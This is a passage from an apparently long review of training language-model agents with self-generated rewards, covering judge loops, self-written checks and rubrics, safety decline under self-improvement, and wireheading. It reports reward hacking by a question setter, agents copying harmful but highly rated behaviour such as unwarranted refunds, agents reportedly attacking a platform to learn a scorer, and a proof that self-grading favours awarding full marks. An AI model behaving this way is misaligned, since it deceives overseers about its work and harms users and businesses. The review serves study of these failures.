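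They also tracked each role separately. The solver's accuracy on the test questions rose with each cycle, and so did the judge's accuracy on a mix of correct answers and wrong ones written by GPT-4o-mini, although another model's mistakes may be easier to spot than the solver's own. To measure the setter, they gave 2,000 of its questions from each cycle to a fixed solver, whose accuracy generally fell. They take this to mean the questions got harder, but ambiguous questions would have the same effect. For example, one generated question asks for a common ingredient of the spice mix baharat that is not typical of a Turkish chicken pudding. The setter's answer was mace, but black pepper, which it had just listed as an ingredient, seems to fit equally well.

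### Questions that nobody could answer

Sun and colleagues then ran the loop without the judge's training phase. It seemed to work for the first two cycles, as the setter wrote harder questions and the solver got better at answering them. By the third cycle, the setter had learned to write questions that were far too difficult or had no answer. The judge's scores on them were close to random, the setter's reward rose, and the solver stopped improving.

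The entropy formula explains why this raised the setter's reward. If the judge marks each of eight attempts right or wrong at random, with equal odds, the setter earns 0.90 on average. A sound question that the solver gets right once in eight attempts earns only 0.54. The formula treats varied marks the same whether the solver sometimes succeeds or the judge is guessing. The filter on new questions could not reliably stop this, because it used scores from the same judge.

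This is reward hacking by the question setter, a role that doesn't exist when people supply the tasks. The solver had no useful questions left to learn from, but it did not deceive the judge.

Restoring the judge's training greatly reduced the problem, and the agent kept improving for longer. Training the judge on its own earlier marks helps because consistent marking is enough to remove the setter's reward for unanswerable questions. If the judge marks every attempt at such a question wrong, the question's entropy is zero.

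Even with consistency, the judge was limited in what it could verify, and progress levelled off after several cycles. In the third cycle, Sun and colleagues added real verification data equal to 1% of the Search-R1 training set. Each real question came with its known answer, labelled correct, and a false answer from GPT-4o-mini, labelled wrong. This made the agent more accurate than self-generated labels alone did.

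In the basic loop, the policy also acts as the judge, and the only outside check is what it finds on Wikipedia when judging. The version with the best results also used known answers and a second model. In both versions, people wrote the instructions for every role, along with other inputs.

### A checking program in place of a verdict

A model can also write a program that does the judging. *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model first explores an environment with its tools, for instance by looking up orders in a simulated shop's database. It then writes a task in four parts: an instruction, a program that checks the result, an example solution and three examples of failure. A filter runs the code and keeps the task only if the solution passes the check and all three failures fail it. The filter kept only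 5.2% of the tasks.

The same model then attempts the surviving tasks. Its own checking program gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the successful trajectories more probable. Zhou and colleagues compared this with an earlier method, Proposer-Agent-Evaluator, in which the model proposes tasks and then judges success by reading the trajectory. The table gives success rates on existing test tasks:

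| Environment | Before training | Model judges trajectories | Model writes checking programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 20.3% | 27.6% | 31.8% |
| Web browsing | 16.2% | 14.0% | 44.9% |
| Retail service | 8.9% | 9.8% | 13.0% |
| Airline service | 2.5% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Average | 12.0% | 12.9% | 23.5% |

Judging trajectories worked only in the calculation environment, where the agent can see all the relevant information from the start. In the other three environments, performance barely improved or got worse. These results give little support to the third premise, at least for a model of this size.

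Besides the judging, the earlier method differs in proposing tasks without exploring first. Another experiment helps to separate the two effects by removing the judging. A 70-billion-parameter model supplied the demonstrations, and training used all of them, whether or not they succeeded. The two kinds of task then gave 30.1% and 32.2%, a much smaller gap than in the table. Unreliable verdicts probably explain a good part of that larger gap, although a strong teacher may also make up for vague tasks.

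One of the researchers hand-labelled 50 trajectories from each of several versions of the method. Requiring the example solution to pass made impossible tasks rarer but false successes more common, because a program that accepts almost anything will also accept the example. Adding the failure cases removed all the false successes. Many false failures remained, often because the instruction left something out, as in "Help me return one of my latest orders". Since training used only successful attempts, a false failure wasted an attempt but didn't teach the model anything wrong.

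More powerful training methods produced better results from the same tasks. In the calculation environment, reinforcement learning with fresh attempts raised the success rate to 43.2%, compared with 31.8% in the table. It was also less stable, and without careful tuning, one method's success rate fell to 0% at the end of training.

Here, a copy of the policy from before training writes the test program, but a code interpreter and the environment's database determine the result. They can show that the program agrees with the model's own examples, but not that it captures the instruction. *VerifierBench* (2026) measures how well agents write checking programs by running the programs on hidden test cases.

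### Credit for single steps

Self-reward can also play a smaller part, correcting individual steps while a program decides whether the whole attempt succeeded. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *StraTA*, trained agents in WebShop and in ALFWorld, a text-based household where a typical task is to put a tissue box on a side table. The policy writes a short strategy before it acts and sees that strategy at every step. After each attempt, the same model rereads its actions and flags the steps that neither followed the strategy nor moved the task forward. Leaving aside penalties for long or malformed outputs, the reward is:

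reward of a step = outcome of the trajectory − 0.1 if the model flagged the step

The environment's own program scores the outcome. It gives 0 for a failure and at most 1 for a success, with less for slower successes. The model gets no reward for its judging.

Xue and colleagues tested the parts of the method on a 3-billion-parameter model. One version added the self-judgement, and another generated extra strategies and kept the ones that differed most:

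| Version | Success on ALFWorld | Success on WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Strategies alone | 79.0% | 64.0% |
| With self-judgement | 81.9% | 66.7% |
| With varied strategies | 87.9% | 64.6% |
| With both | 88.6% | 73.4% |

Self-judgement added about three points when used alone. When combined with varied strategies, it added almost nothing in ALFWorld but nearly nine points in WebShop. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the full method succeeded in 84.2% of WebShop tasks, compared with 71.5% for the ordinary group-relative method.

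Lowering the penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 barely changed the smaller model's success in WebShop, from 73.4% to 73.3%, but raising it to 1.0 cut success to 61.8%, which is worse than with no self-judgement. At a penalty of 1.0, a flagged step in a successful attempt scores no better than an unflagged step in a failed one.

The way group-relative training rescales rewards may explain this. Suppose every attempt at a task fails, and the model flags one step in ten for a penalty. All steps share the same outcome, so only the flags make their rewards differ. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives flagged steps an advantage of −3 and the others +0.33, whether the penalty is 0.1 or 0.01. Self-judgement therefore becomes the whole training signal when all attempts fail, though it is only a minor correction when some succeed.

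To check the flags' accuracy, Xue and colleagues compared them with GPT-5.5's judgements of the same steps, using 200 trajectories from the start of training and 200 from after 50 training steps. Agreement rose from 72.6% to 90.1%. At the start, the model flagged 74.1% of the steps that GPT-5.5 considered problematic, and later it flagged 89.2%. The share of flags that GPT-5.5 agreed with barely changed, from 80.3% to 80.9%, so about one flag in five still fell on a step that GPT-5.5 considered acceptable. Judging from these figures, problematic steps fell from roughly 62% of all steps to 31%, which accounts for some of the rise in agreement.

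In the StraTA paper, GPT-5.5 also audited 200 trajectories from each environment for agents that only appeared to follow their strategy. It confirmed no deception but suspected it in 1.5% of the ALFWorld trajectories and 3.0% of the WebShop ones. StraTA's policy judges itself, but the reward still includes a reliable outside check on the outcome. The audit is therefore reassuring about adding a small self-judged penalty to such a check, but we can learn little from it about agents whose only reward is their own judgement.

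### Finding the step that mattered

GPT-5.5's opinion of a step may differ from the step's real effect. Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, estimated real effects in ALFWorld by returning the environment to the moment before an action. From there, a frozen policy finished the task many times, either after the original action or after one of four alternatives:

credit of an action = success rate after it − average success rate after the alternatives

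If the agent succeeds 60% of the time after opening a certain drawer and 20% of the time after the alternatives, opening the drawer earns a credit of 0.4. Unlike a verdict, this measure does not require judging the step itself, but it does require an environment that can return to an earlier state and a program that detects success.

Zhang compared the estimates with two scores that take less computation. For each trajectory, a rank correlation measured how closely a score's ordering of the steps matched that of the estimates, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. Scores from a separate judge model with 72 billion parameters had a median correlation of 0.114, which is weak but unlikely to be due to chance. Scores based on the probability a model assigns to each action when given the outcome had a median of 0.019, which Zhang could not distinguish from zero.

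Some of this weakness may come from the replays used to evaluate the judge. Even with 16 repetitions per action, two independent sets of replays had a rank correlation of only 0.33 across all steps. With that many repetitions, the judge's median correlation was 0.775, but Zhang could calculate a correlation for only 13 of 43 trajectories, and the uncertainty range extended down to zero.

Zhang also tested whether the scores could be used to find a useful step to change in 30 failed trajectories. One method picked, from four steps, the one where the policy had been least confident. Replacing the action there with the best of the tested alternatives raised success by 8.5 percentage points over repeating the original action. But this was only 3.3 points better than doing the same at a randomly chosen step, a difference that could be chance, so the result does not show that the method found the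 decisive mistake.

Step rewards could also come from the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes while processing text. Researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts from these vectors whether a step is correct. Kim, In and colleagues (2026) found in *PAIR* that such probes become unreliable once a trajectory contains an error. They built a test in which some steps fluently continued an earlier mistake and others corrected it. The probes ranked the corrections no higher than the continued mistakes, and sometimes lower.

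If such a probe were used as a reward, it would penalize an agent for repairing its errors. This would be especially damaging because Zhu and colleagues found that training on outcomes helped most with recovery after a mistake. Kim and colleagues suggest that hidden states reflect whether a step is consistent with the steps before it, which matches correctness only while those earlier steps are right.

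Probes of attention, meaning which earlier words the model draws on, were more reliable than hidden-state probes after errors but less reliable on trajectories without errors. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a second classifier to correct the hidden-state score using attention. On ToolBench, a set of tool-use tasks, the combination ranked a correct step above an incorrect one 81% of the time, compared with 77% for a standard hidden-state probe. The signal comes from the policy's own activity, but the classifiers are trained on steps labeled correct or incorrect, so training them still requires an outside check.

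### Accurate judging without improvement

None of these experiments shows how often a better judge leads to a better agent. *S³Gym* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) studied this link in seven text-based games. With each move, the model predicts the move's immediate score. The model learns from these predictions while the real score stays hidden, and then plays under stricter rules. The same model is therefore both policy and judge, and the outside check measures the result without guiding the learning.

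In one experiment, they repeatedly fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its own games, keeping moves that it had scored highly and removing or correcting the rest. The results varied widely:

- In Trust Evolution, where players choose whether to cooperate or cheat, the score rose from 0 to as high as 30 and stayed above 0 at 18 of 19 checkpoints.
- In Plants-vs-Zombies, the score fell from 23 to 6 at the first checkpoint and never recovered.
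- In Minesweeper, Tetris and the number puzzle Nullify, the score stayed at 0 throughout.
- In Snake and a chess-like puzzle, there were only brief or very small gains.

Imitating highly scored moves is similar to training a model on its own top-scoring answers, which Yuan and colleagues tried without seeing any improvement. Shi and colleagues suggest several possible causes of the collapse in Plants-vs-Zombies, including faulty self-judgement and the change from lenient to strict rules, but their experiment does not distinguish between them.

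They also compared predicted and real scores across 116,117 moves by seven larger models, which learned from earlier games in their prompts rather than through retraining. The models correctly predicted whether a move would earn points 88.1% of the time in Plants-vs-Zombies, 66.5% in Trust Evolution and 49.6% in the chess puzzle. Many moves earn nothing, so the high figures are less impressive. Even so, Qwen3-8B surprisingly gained most in a game where the larger models predicted poorly and lost most in the one where they predicted best.

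Periods of more accurate judging were not followed by larger gains (correlation −0.010). Each evaluation covered only three games, so random variation could hide a modest relationship, but there is no sign of a strong one. A model may recognise that a move lost points without working out what to do next time. When Shi and colleagues had models summarise their experience as advice, the summaries helped most in games where a short rule was enough, such as Tetris, where the rule was to keep the stack flat. In Snake, a general warning to avoid walls was not enough to work out which way to turn.

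### Testing a reward before using it

In Agentic Self-Learning, the setter found the judge's weakness during training. Looking for such weaknesses before training would be safer. *Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) does this for office work, where many results can be acceptable. One of its examples is a weekly report that gives a completion rate of 92% when the source data give 78%. A judge that reads only the report could easily pass it.

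Their system builds a separate set of checks for each task:

1. Three language models draft requirements from the task, then revise them after seeing a few initial attempts.
2. Another component turns each requirement into a check. Some checks are code, such as recalculating the completion rate, and others are a model's judgement of specific evidence. Every verdict records the evidence behind it.
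3. The system tests the checks on cases that should pass, cases with deliberate errors and near misses. Language models that can't see the checks label these cases. The system accepts a repair only if it fixes a failure and loses no case that the checks already got right.
4. The checks then stay fixed while the agent revises its work, and a panel of models chooses among the results. Changes to the checks wait until the next round.

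Feng and colleagues tested the system on two sets of tasks, WorkBuddy Bench Office and Claw-Eval, whose official graders were not used to build the checks. When the official grader ranked one of two results higher, the checks gave the same ranking or a tie in 82.3% of cases on the first set and 80.5% on the second. The share of tasks that the agent completed successfully in all three attempts rose from 45.0% to 54.0% on the first set and from 78.4% to 83.7% on the second. Its average score rose by 1.2 and 2.0 points out of 100, respectively, though the 1.2-point gain could be due to chance.

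The agreement may overstate how good the checks are. DeepSeek V4 Flash was both the agent and the judge inside Claw-Eval's grader, so the two could miss the same errors. The WorkBuddy grader relied mostly on fixed rules, which makes its similar result more convincing. The process also takes many more model calls than a single attempt, and Feng and colleagues did not compare it with putting the same effort into ordinary repeated attempts.

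The agent's weights never changed in these experiments. Feng and colleagues propose using the checks as a reward for reinforcement learning but did not try this, so it is unknown whether the checks would remain reliable over thousands of updates. The panel of judges for Claw-Eval also included models from other developers, so the judge is not simply the policy. The agent works without official grades, but models label the test cases, and the repair rule preserves a wrong label as firmly as a correct one.

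Testing cannot reveal a requirement that none of the models proposed. For the father's present, they might check the price, the delivery date and whether the gift suits someone who likes fishing. If none of them checks what he already owns, the agent can pass every test and buy him a reel he already has.

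## What people still specify, and what goes unscored

An agent that buys the father a reel he already has may have followed every instruction it received, because nobody told it to check what he owns. Under the fifth premise, the customer's sentence is enough, so nobody should have to add that instruction.

When people say that self-reward removes the reward, they may mean any of three things:

- Training uses no number.
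- Training uses a number, but no person writes the formula for it.
- No person specifies what is wanted.

Self-reward usually removes only the formula. Training still runs on numbers, and people still specify much of what they want.

### Whether a number remains

The judge in Yuan and colleagues' loop scores answers out of 5, and the judge in Agentic Self-Learning marks them 1 or 0. DPO doesn't seem to need such scores, because it only needs to know which of two answers is better. A judge could compare the two answers directly.

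DPO nevertheless fits numbers to these comparisons. Suppose the judge compares the two presents many times and prefers the reel 80% of the time. The average loss is lowest when σ(z) = 0.8, which gives:

z = log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39

Here z is the difference between the implicit rewards of the two answers. If the judge also prefers a day on the lake to the mug 95% of the time, z for that pair is log(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94. The fitted rewards then place the day on the lake 1.56 points above the reel, although nobody has compared those two presents or said how much better either is than the mug. Training therefore produces numerical rewards from pairs that record only which answer was preferred.

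The group-relative method needs numerical scores from the start, so a developer who has only a ranking must convert it. Scoring four attempts 4, 3, 2 and 1 gives advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The developer chose this even spacing, and it stays the same even if the best two attempts are nearly equal and the other two are terrible. Still, people no longer have to supply the scores themselves, which helps when a customer can say which present is better but not by how much.

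### Where the formula went

Sun and colleagues set out to train agents without human-curated datasets or predefined rule-based rewards. Their method replaces the rule with a judge's verdict for the agent that answers questions. But the question setter's reward is the entropy of the judge's marks, a formula the researchers wrote. The setter exploited this formula by asking unanswerable questions.

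The researchers also instructed the setter to write only factual questions that can be solved, can't be answered without the search tool, and have exactly one concrete thing as the answer. These requirements make the answers much easier to judge. They also exclude requests like "a present my father would like", which has many acceptable answers and isn't a question of fact.

In rubric-based self-reward, people write the criteria in words, and small differences in wording can matter a lot. Yuan and colleagues tried two rubrics on the same model before choosing one. Both used a five-point scale and reserved the top mark for an expert, engaging answer written from an AI assistant's perspective. One told the judge to add up points for separate qualities, while the other described five grades and told the judge to pick one.

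| | Adding up points | Picking a grade |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ordered as people ordered them | 65.1% | 26.6% |
| Rank correlation with human rankings | 0.25 | −0.18 |

Tied scores may account for some of the low agreement in the second column, but the negative correlation means the judge tended to rank answers in the wrong order. Training on its scores could have made the model worse. The gap of 38.5 percentage points between the rubrics is far larger than the 3.0 points that two rounds of self-reward added to the judge's agreement with people. The model had seen no examples of judging at this stage, and such examples might have narrowed the gap.

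The researchers could tell which rubric was better because they could compare the scores with human rankings. Simonds and colleagues used an answer-checking program in the same way. Someone who has only the customer's sentence can't make such a comparison.

Writing a rubric, like writing a formula, involves deciding what to value. The rubric used by Yuan and colleagues rewards answers written from an AI assistant's perspective, so advice on fishing reels in the voice of an experienced angler could lose a point, however useful it was to the customer. Yuan and colleagues also instructed the judge to use knowledge from web searches as necessary, although the model couldn't search the web.

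### Kimi K2's self-critique reward

Self-reward has also been part of the training of a large commercial model. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, a model with over a trillion parameters. For tasks such as mathematics and programming, the reward came from known answers and tests. For creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 judged its own outputs as follows:

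1. The developers collected public and in-house preference data and used it to teach K2 to act as a critic.
2. K2 writes several responses to a general prompt.
3. As critic, K2 compares the responses two at a time against a set of rubrics and ranks them. Core rubrics express the values that the company wants its assistant to have, and prescriptive rubrics are meant to prevent reward hacking. The company's data team also writes rubrics for particular kinds of request.
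4. The ranking provides the signal for training K2 to write better responses.
5. Meanwhile, K2 attempts tasks that a program can check, and the results are used to keep updating the critic.

The developers can make some criteria mandatory, but K2 retains some freedom to weigh the rubrics against its own inclinations.

The last step is meant to keep the critic accurate as the policy changes. Suppose K2 writes two programs for the same task, and one passes the tests while the other fails. If the critic prefers the failing program, training can use the test results to correct it. Because K2 has just written both programs, the correction applies to the kinds of mistake K2 currently makes. A critic trained once on old examples wouldn't get this benefit.

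According to the technical report, the improvement should carry over to tasks that no program can check. Moonshot AI's own summary, *Kimi K2*, gives writing a research report as an example. Some of it plausibly will carry over, since checking a claim against the evidence helps with both kinds of task. But recognising a failed program has little to do with knowing whether a father would prefer a reel or a mug. On research proposals, most of the models that Baig and colleagues tested did little better than chance at predicting experts' preferences.

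*Kimi K2 Technical Report* describes training agents mostly with signals other than the self-critique reward. Software tasks built from real code changes on GitHub come with automated tests. For general tool use, a language model judged simulated trajectories against a rubric written for each task, and K2 learned from those that passed. The self-critique reward is therefore better evidence about training a model to write well than about training an agent to act.

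### What people supplied

The table lists what people supplied in three systems, including the data and fixed models they chose.

| | Self-rewarding loop (Yuan and colleagues) | Agentic Self-Learning | Kimi K2's self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | One five-point rubric for every prompt | Instructions to judge correctness; rules for acceptable questions | Core, prescriptive and request-specific rubrics |
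| Seed examples | 3,200 human-written answers; 1,630 evaluations filtered by human rankings | None for training; a sample question and answer in the prompt | Public and in-house preference data |
| Source of tasks | A fixed model imitating example prompts | The model itself, starting from given topics | General prompts; checkable tasks from experts, public datasets and GitHub |
| Thresholds and fixed rules | Four answers per prompt; three scorings each; ties dropped | Minimum validity score; harder questions if over half of attempts pass | Some mandatory criteria; only moderately difficult checkable problems in mathematics, science and logic |
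| Outside checks | Human rankings; Claude 2 to decide when to stop | Wikipedia; known answers in the best version | Known answers and program tests |

All three systems need more input from people than a customer's sentence, but most of that input is reusable. Yuan and colleagues used one rubric to produce 10,906 preference pairs, whereas WebShop needed a worker to write each of its 12,087 requests. In their survey of training with less human supervision, Yang and colleagues say this change reduces the recurring effort of evaluating or designing every training example. They add that human intent remains essential and can enter through objectives, initial data, tools, environments, safety constraints and independent audits.

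The source of tasks matters too, because a reward can only improve behaviour that the tasks bring out. Yuan and colleagues took their prompts from a fixed model to save time. When they tested whether the self-rewarding models could write new prompts, every model succeeded in all 30 trials, although the later models often answered the prompts as well. The researchers would still prefer prompts from real users, so that the model learns what users need.

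### A model that writes its own criteria

A model could write the criteria as well. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think-with-Rubrics*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write a rubric for each request and then answer the request. Each rubric contains hard rules, which count double, and broader principles:

score = (2 × hard rules met + principles met) / (2 × number of hard rules + number of principles)

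Suppose the model writes two hard rules for the father's present, "costs under 50 dollars" and "relates to fishing", and one principle, "feels personal". A standard reel for 40 dollars meets both rules but not the principle, so it scores 4/5. The model could raise that score to 1 by leaving out the principle or by replacing the whole rubric with "names a present".

Yu and colleagues recognised this risk and added a reward for writing a suitable number of criteria:

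count reward = 1 − |number of criteria − 10| / 5, but never below 0

A rubric with ten criteria scores 1, one with seven scores 0.4, and one with five or fewer scores 0. The researchers based the range on a public dataset of rubrics, nearly all of which contain 5 to 15 criteria. The rule prevents very short rubrics, but ten trivial criteria score as high as ten demanding ones.

In the main comparison, the researchers trained the model on its own rubrics, on reference rubrics from the dataset, or on both. They measured how well it followed instructions and, separately, how accurately another model judged answers using the trained model's rubrics.

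| Training | Instruction following | Judging accuracy with the model's rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 53.2 | 71.7% |
| Reference rubrics only | 56.8 | 74.6% |
| Own rubrics only | 57.2 | 68.1% |
| Both | 57.9 | 73.6% |

When trained only on its own rubrics, the model followed instructions about as well as when trained on the reference rubrics, but its rubrics became less useful for judging. Yu and colleagues conclude that these rubrics serve as cues for the model's own writing and aren't better criteria in general. They attribute the gain in instruction following to the model following its own rubrics more closely. On one benchmark, its answers' average score on its own rubrics rose from 58.9 to 69.0, but training only on reference rubrics raised that score to 68.7, so the explanation doesn't distinguish the two rewards well. The score could also have risen because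 the criteria became easier to meet.

The tests suited the method because many of the criteria were already in the requests. One request, for example, was for advice in capital letters and no more than 30 words. A model can copy those requirements into a rubric, but it can't do that with the father's tastes when the request doesn't mention them.

The experiment was also not fully self-rewarding. The model first learned the format from 5,000 examples written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a separate model, trained for the purpose, decided whether each answer met the criteria. The experiment also lacked a safeguard used by Feng and colleagues, who tested model-written criteria before relying on them.

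### Agents that choose their own goals

An agent could also choose its own goals. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) presents such an agent, LMA3, which learns in a text-based world. A pretrained language model describes what the agent has achieved, suggests new goals and provides a reward for each goal, so people don't write a list of goals or any reward functions.

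This approach comes closer to removing the specification, but human preferences still enter through the language model. The researchers use it as an imperfect stand-in for human culture, so that the agent's goals reflect common sense and human interests. Letting the agent choose its own goals helps it learn a wide range of skills, but when a customer wants one particular thing done, somebody still has to tell the agent what that is.

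Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents for Spontaneous, Reward-Free Self-Evolution via World Knowledge Exploration*, describe an agent that explores a website before it has any task there. The agent writes notes on what it finds and uses them when a task arrives. This exploration uses no reward, but the training that taught the agent to explore did:

reward for a set of notes = success rate with the notes − success rate without them

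The researchers calculated these success rates from 600 questions with known answers across 20 websites. If an agent answers 12 of a site's 30 questions correctly without notes and 18 with them, the reward for the notes is 0.2. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, first wrote three sets of notes for each site, and the agent learned to imitate the process behind the most useful set. The agent then practised writing notes itself over two further rounds, learning from the attempts with the highest reward.

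The results for Qwen3-30B show how much the training mattered:

| | WebWalker | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | 22.0% | 41.1% |
| Notes written without this training | 19.5% | 40.8% |
| Notes written after training | 40.9% | 57.4% |

Telling the untrained model to explore did not help. It improved only after training with a numerical reward, a formula that people wrote and an answer key. Zhang and colleagues state that the reward is needed during training, so "reward-free" describes only how the finished agent operates. After training, the agent's weights no longer change, so it needs no reward. Most language models in use also have fixed weights, although this agent continues to learn about new sites through its notes.

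### What nobody scored

Even a good specification usually covers only the task. Suppose the sneakers cost 95 dollars, but the shopping agent can bring the price down to 85 by signing the customer up for a paid membership. WebShop's formula would give the purchase full marks. A language-model judge has an advantage over the formula because it could penalize the sign-up without a rule against it, but it may also miss the sign-up or give it no weight. Yuan and colleagues suggested using their judge to evaluate safety and thought safety might improve as the judge improved, but they didn't test this.

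In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied how safety changes when agents improve themselves for other purposes. Some of the models they tested were trained with Absolute Zero, in which a model sets itself programming tasks and learns from solving them. Every model responded less safely to harmful requests after training than before. When they repeated the training on two 7-billion-parameter models and tested them every 10 steps for 200 steps, safety declined gradually.

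A model can become less safe during training even when the judge is reliable and the training data contain nothing harmful. Absolute Zero checks solutions by running code, but nothing in the reward favours refusing a dangerous request, so updates that make the model better at programming can weaken its refusals without lowering the reward. Shao and colleagues tried a short course of safety training afterwards, which raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate.

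SEAgent, a computer-use agent that plans its own curriculum, showed a similar loss. Before training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but afterwards it carried out the instructions and no longer avoided the websites.

An agent can change in this way even if its weights stay fixed. In another experiment, a programming agent solved software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had worked. With these strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of harmful programming requests, down from 99.4%, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

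Shao and colleagues also gave models records of past interactions and user ratings in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In over 60% of cases, leading models copied whatever had earned good ratings, even when it harmed the user or the business. Without the records, none did. In a simulated run of 100 rounds, a customer-service agent behaved well until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60, it had begun to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. Telling models to treat the records as references and decide for themselves reduced the average rate of unsafe behaviour from 71.8% to 51.4%.

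The same can happen when a program optimises how an agent's components work together. After 20 rounds of optimisation for programming success, one system refused 5.6% of harmful requests, down from 36.3%. The new design, which looked harmless, generated three solutions and picked the best. The selection step favoured detailed solutions, so for a harmful request it could choose working malicious code over a crude simulation.

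Some of the experiments provide less evidence about self-improvement. When Shao and colleagues gave agents software with hidden malicious code, even the best agent refused to turn it into a tool in only 7.3% of cases. That is a serious weakness, but the test didn't compare the agents before and after learning, so it doesn't show that learning caused it.

### Adding an outside supervisor

*ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate language model as a supervisor to Absolute Zero and to R-Zero, a similar method. The supervisor reviews the proposed task, the plan, the reasoning, the output and the result of running it, and points out mistakes and risks without supplying solutions. A summary of its comments goes into the prompt for the next training step, and the original reward stays in place.

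The researchers also tested a simpler remedy, in which the model trained with a fixed set of safety rules in its prompt. The table shows the average rate at which harmful requests succeeded, so lower is better:

| Model | Before self-training | Self-training alone | With fixed rules | With supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, 3B coder | 15.6% | 24.1% | 23.5% | 22.5% |
| Absolute Zero, 7B | 20.9% | 19.7% | 19.6% | 19.1% |
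| Absolute Zero, 7B coder | 18.2% | 21.1% | 19.7% | 16.2% |
| Absolute Zero, 14B coder | 13.7% | 15.6% | 15.0% | 13.9% |
| R-Zero, 4B | 20.1% | 16.0% | 14.1% | 10.0% |
| R-Zero, 8B | 19.2% | 12.8% | 11.2% | 7.9% |

Of the three kinds of training, the one with the supervisor gave every model the lowest success rate for harmful requests. Scores in programming and mathematics stayed within two points of those from self-training alone. After self-training, harmful requests succeeded more often in the three coder models but less often in the other three, which does not fit the finding that self-training always makes models less safe.

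A second test, based on the work of Shao and colleagues, supports the concern more clearly. It measures how often a model resists copying past behaviour that earned good ratings but was harmful. Self-training lowered resistance in five of the six models. In the 8-billion-parameter R-Zero model, resistance fell from 61.0% to 34.1% with self-training but rose to 73.2% with the supervisor. The percentages are consistent with 41 test cases, so each case would change the result by about 2.4 points and small differences mean little.

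The supervisor's comments on the results of running the code were the most useful. Removing them lowered performance by an average of 14.3% across the five measures of ability and safety. Removing comments on the reasoning lowered it by 6.2%, and removing comments on the other stages lowered it by less. The supervisor therefore worked best when a program had already checked the solution. Reviewing only 30% to 40% of the material gave most of the benefit, which limits the extra work.

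The supervisor is another language model, but people wrote its instructions, which list risks such as malicious actions, data leaks and unsafe tools. The instructions also warn against "illogical overcompensation to satisfy historical preferences", with an example that mentions refunding a user. That warning closely matches the behaviour in the resistance test, so some of the improvement may be because researchers named the mistake in advance.

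## When the agent raises its own score instead of doing the task

A customer-service agent that grants refunds to earn good ratings raises its score without serving the business any better. This contradicts the fourth premise, that a higher score means a better result even after thousands of updates.

### Reward hacking and wireheading

Suppose the shopping agent buys the "Best Dad" mug and writes a short report, which a judge scores out of 5. The agent could raise its score in two ways without choosing a better present. It could write a more persuasive report, calling the mug a timeless gift that it chose after careful research. Or, if it had access to where the training program stores the score, it could enter a 5 itself.

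The persuasive report is ordinary reward hacking. The training program receives the score the judge gave, but that score reflects the quality of the report more than that of the present. Entering the 5 is *wireheading*, the kind of reward hacking in which the agent controls the measurement that produces its reward. The name comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats compulsively stimulated the pleasure centres of their brains through implanted electrodes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) applied the term to agents whose actions physically replace their objective function.

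*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) separates reward gaming, which exploits a flawed reward, from reward tampering, which interferes with the process that computes it. A better reward model can in principle solve gaming, but not tampering, which bypasses or changes the model. A more careful judge might detect the misleading report on the mug, but it could not stop the agent from overwriting the score afterwards.

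*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes feedback tampering, in which an agent influences how its reward function learns. A self-rewarding model comes close to this by design, because every update to the policy also changes the judge, but that change is a side effect of the training algorithm, not an action the agent takes.

The earlier failures, such as the collapse under majority voting and the question setter that exploited its judge, were reward hacking without wireheading, since neither model could write its own reward. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, mainly to learn how their evaluation's scorer worked. This was not self-reward either, because the scorer was separate from the agents.

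### A model that awards its own grade

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) analyses the simplest form of wireheading. Each action consists of an answer and a grade between 0 and 1, and the grade is the reward. The true quality of the answer does not affect training.

The agent tries to maximise its total reward over time. A discount γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much later rewards count: a reward one step later counts γ times as much, one two steps later γ² times as much, and so on. The analysis makes three assumptions:

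- No reward exceeds 1.
- The agent can always take an action that earns exactly 1. Here, that is any answer with a grade of 1.
- An honest action earns at most r on average, where r is less than 1.

The *dominance lemma* states that awarding itself full marks is worth more to the agent than any honest action, by at least 1 − r. The proof takes three steps:

1. Full marks at every step are worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ). No behaviour can earn more, because no reward exceeds 1.
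2. An honest action earns at most r now. Everything after it is worth at most γ / (1 − γ), even if the agent awards itself full marks from then on.
3. The difference is at least 1 / (1 − γ) − γ / (1 − γ) − r = 1 − r.

If an honest action earns at most 0.6 and full marks are 1, giving itself full marks is worth at least 0.4 more to the agent, whatever the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.9, full marks at every step are worth 10, while one honest action followed by full marks is worth at most 9.6. With γ = 0, the values are 1 and at most 0.6. Making the agent care more about the future doesn't help, because it can still give itself full marks later.

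The lemma describes the best available behaviour, which training may not find. It also doesn't imply that the answers will be bad. A fishing reel graded 1 earns the same reward as a mug graded 1, so the reward neither encourages nor discourages good work.

### What happened when the grade became the reward

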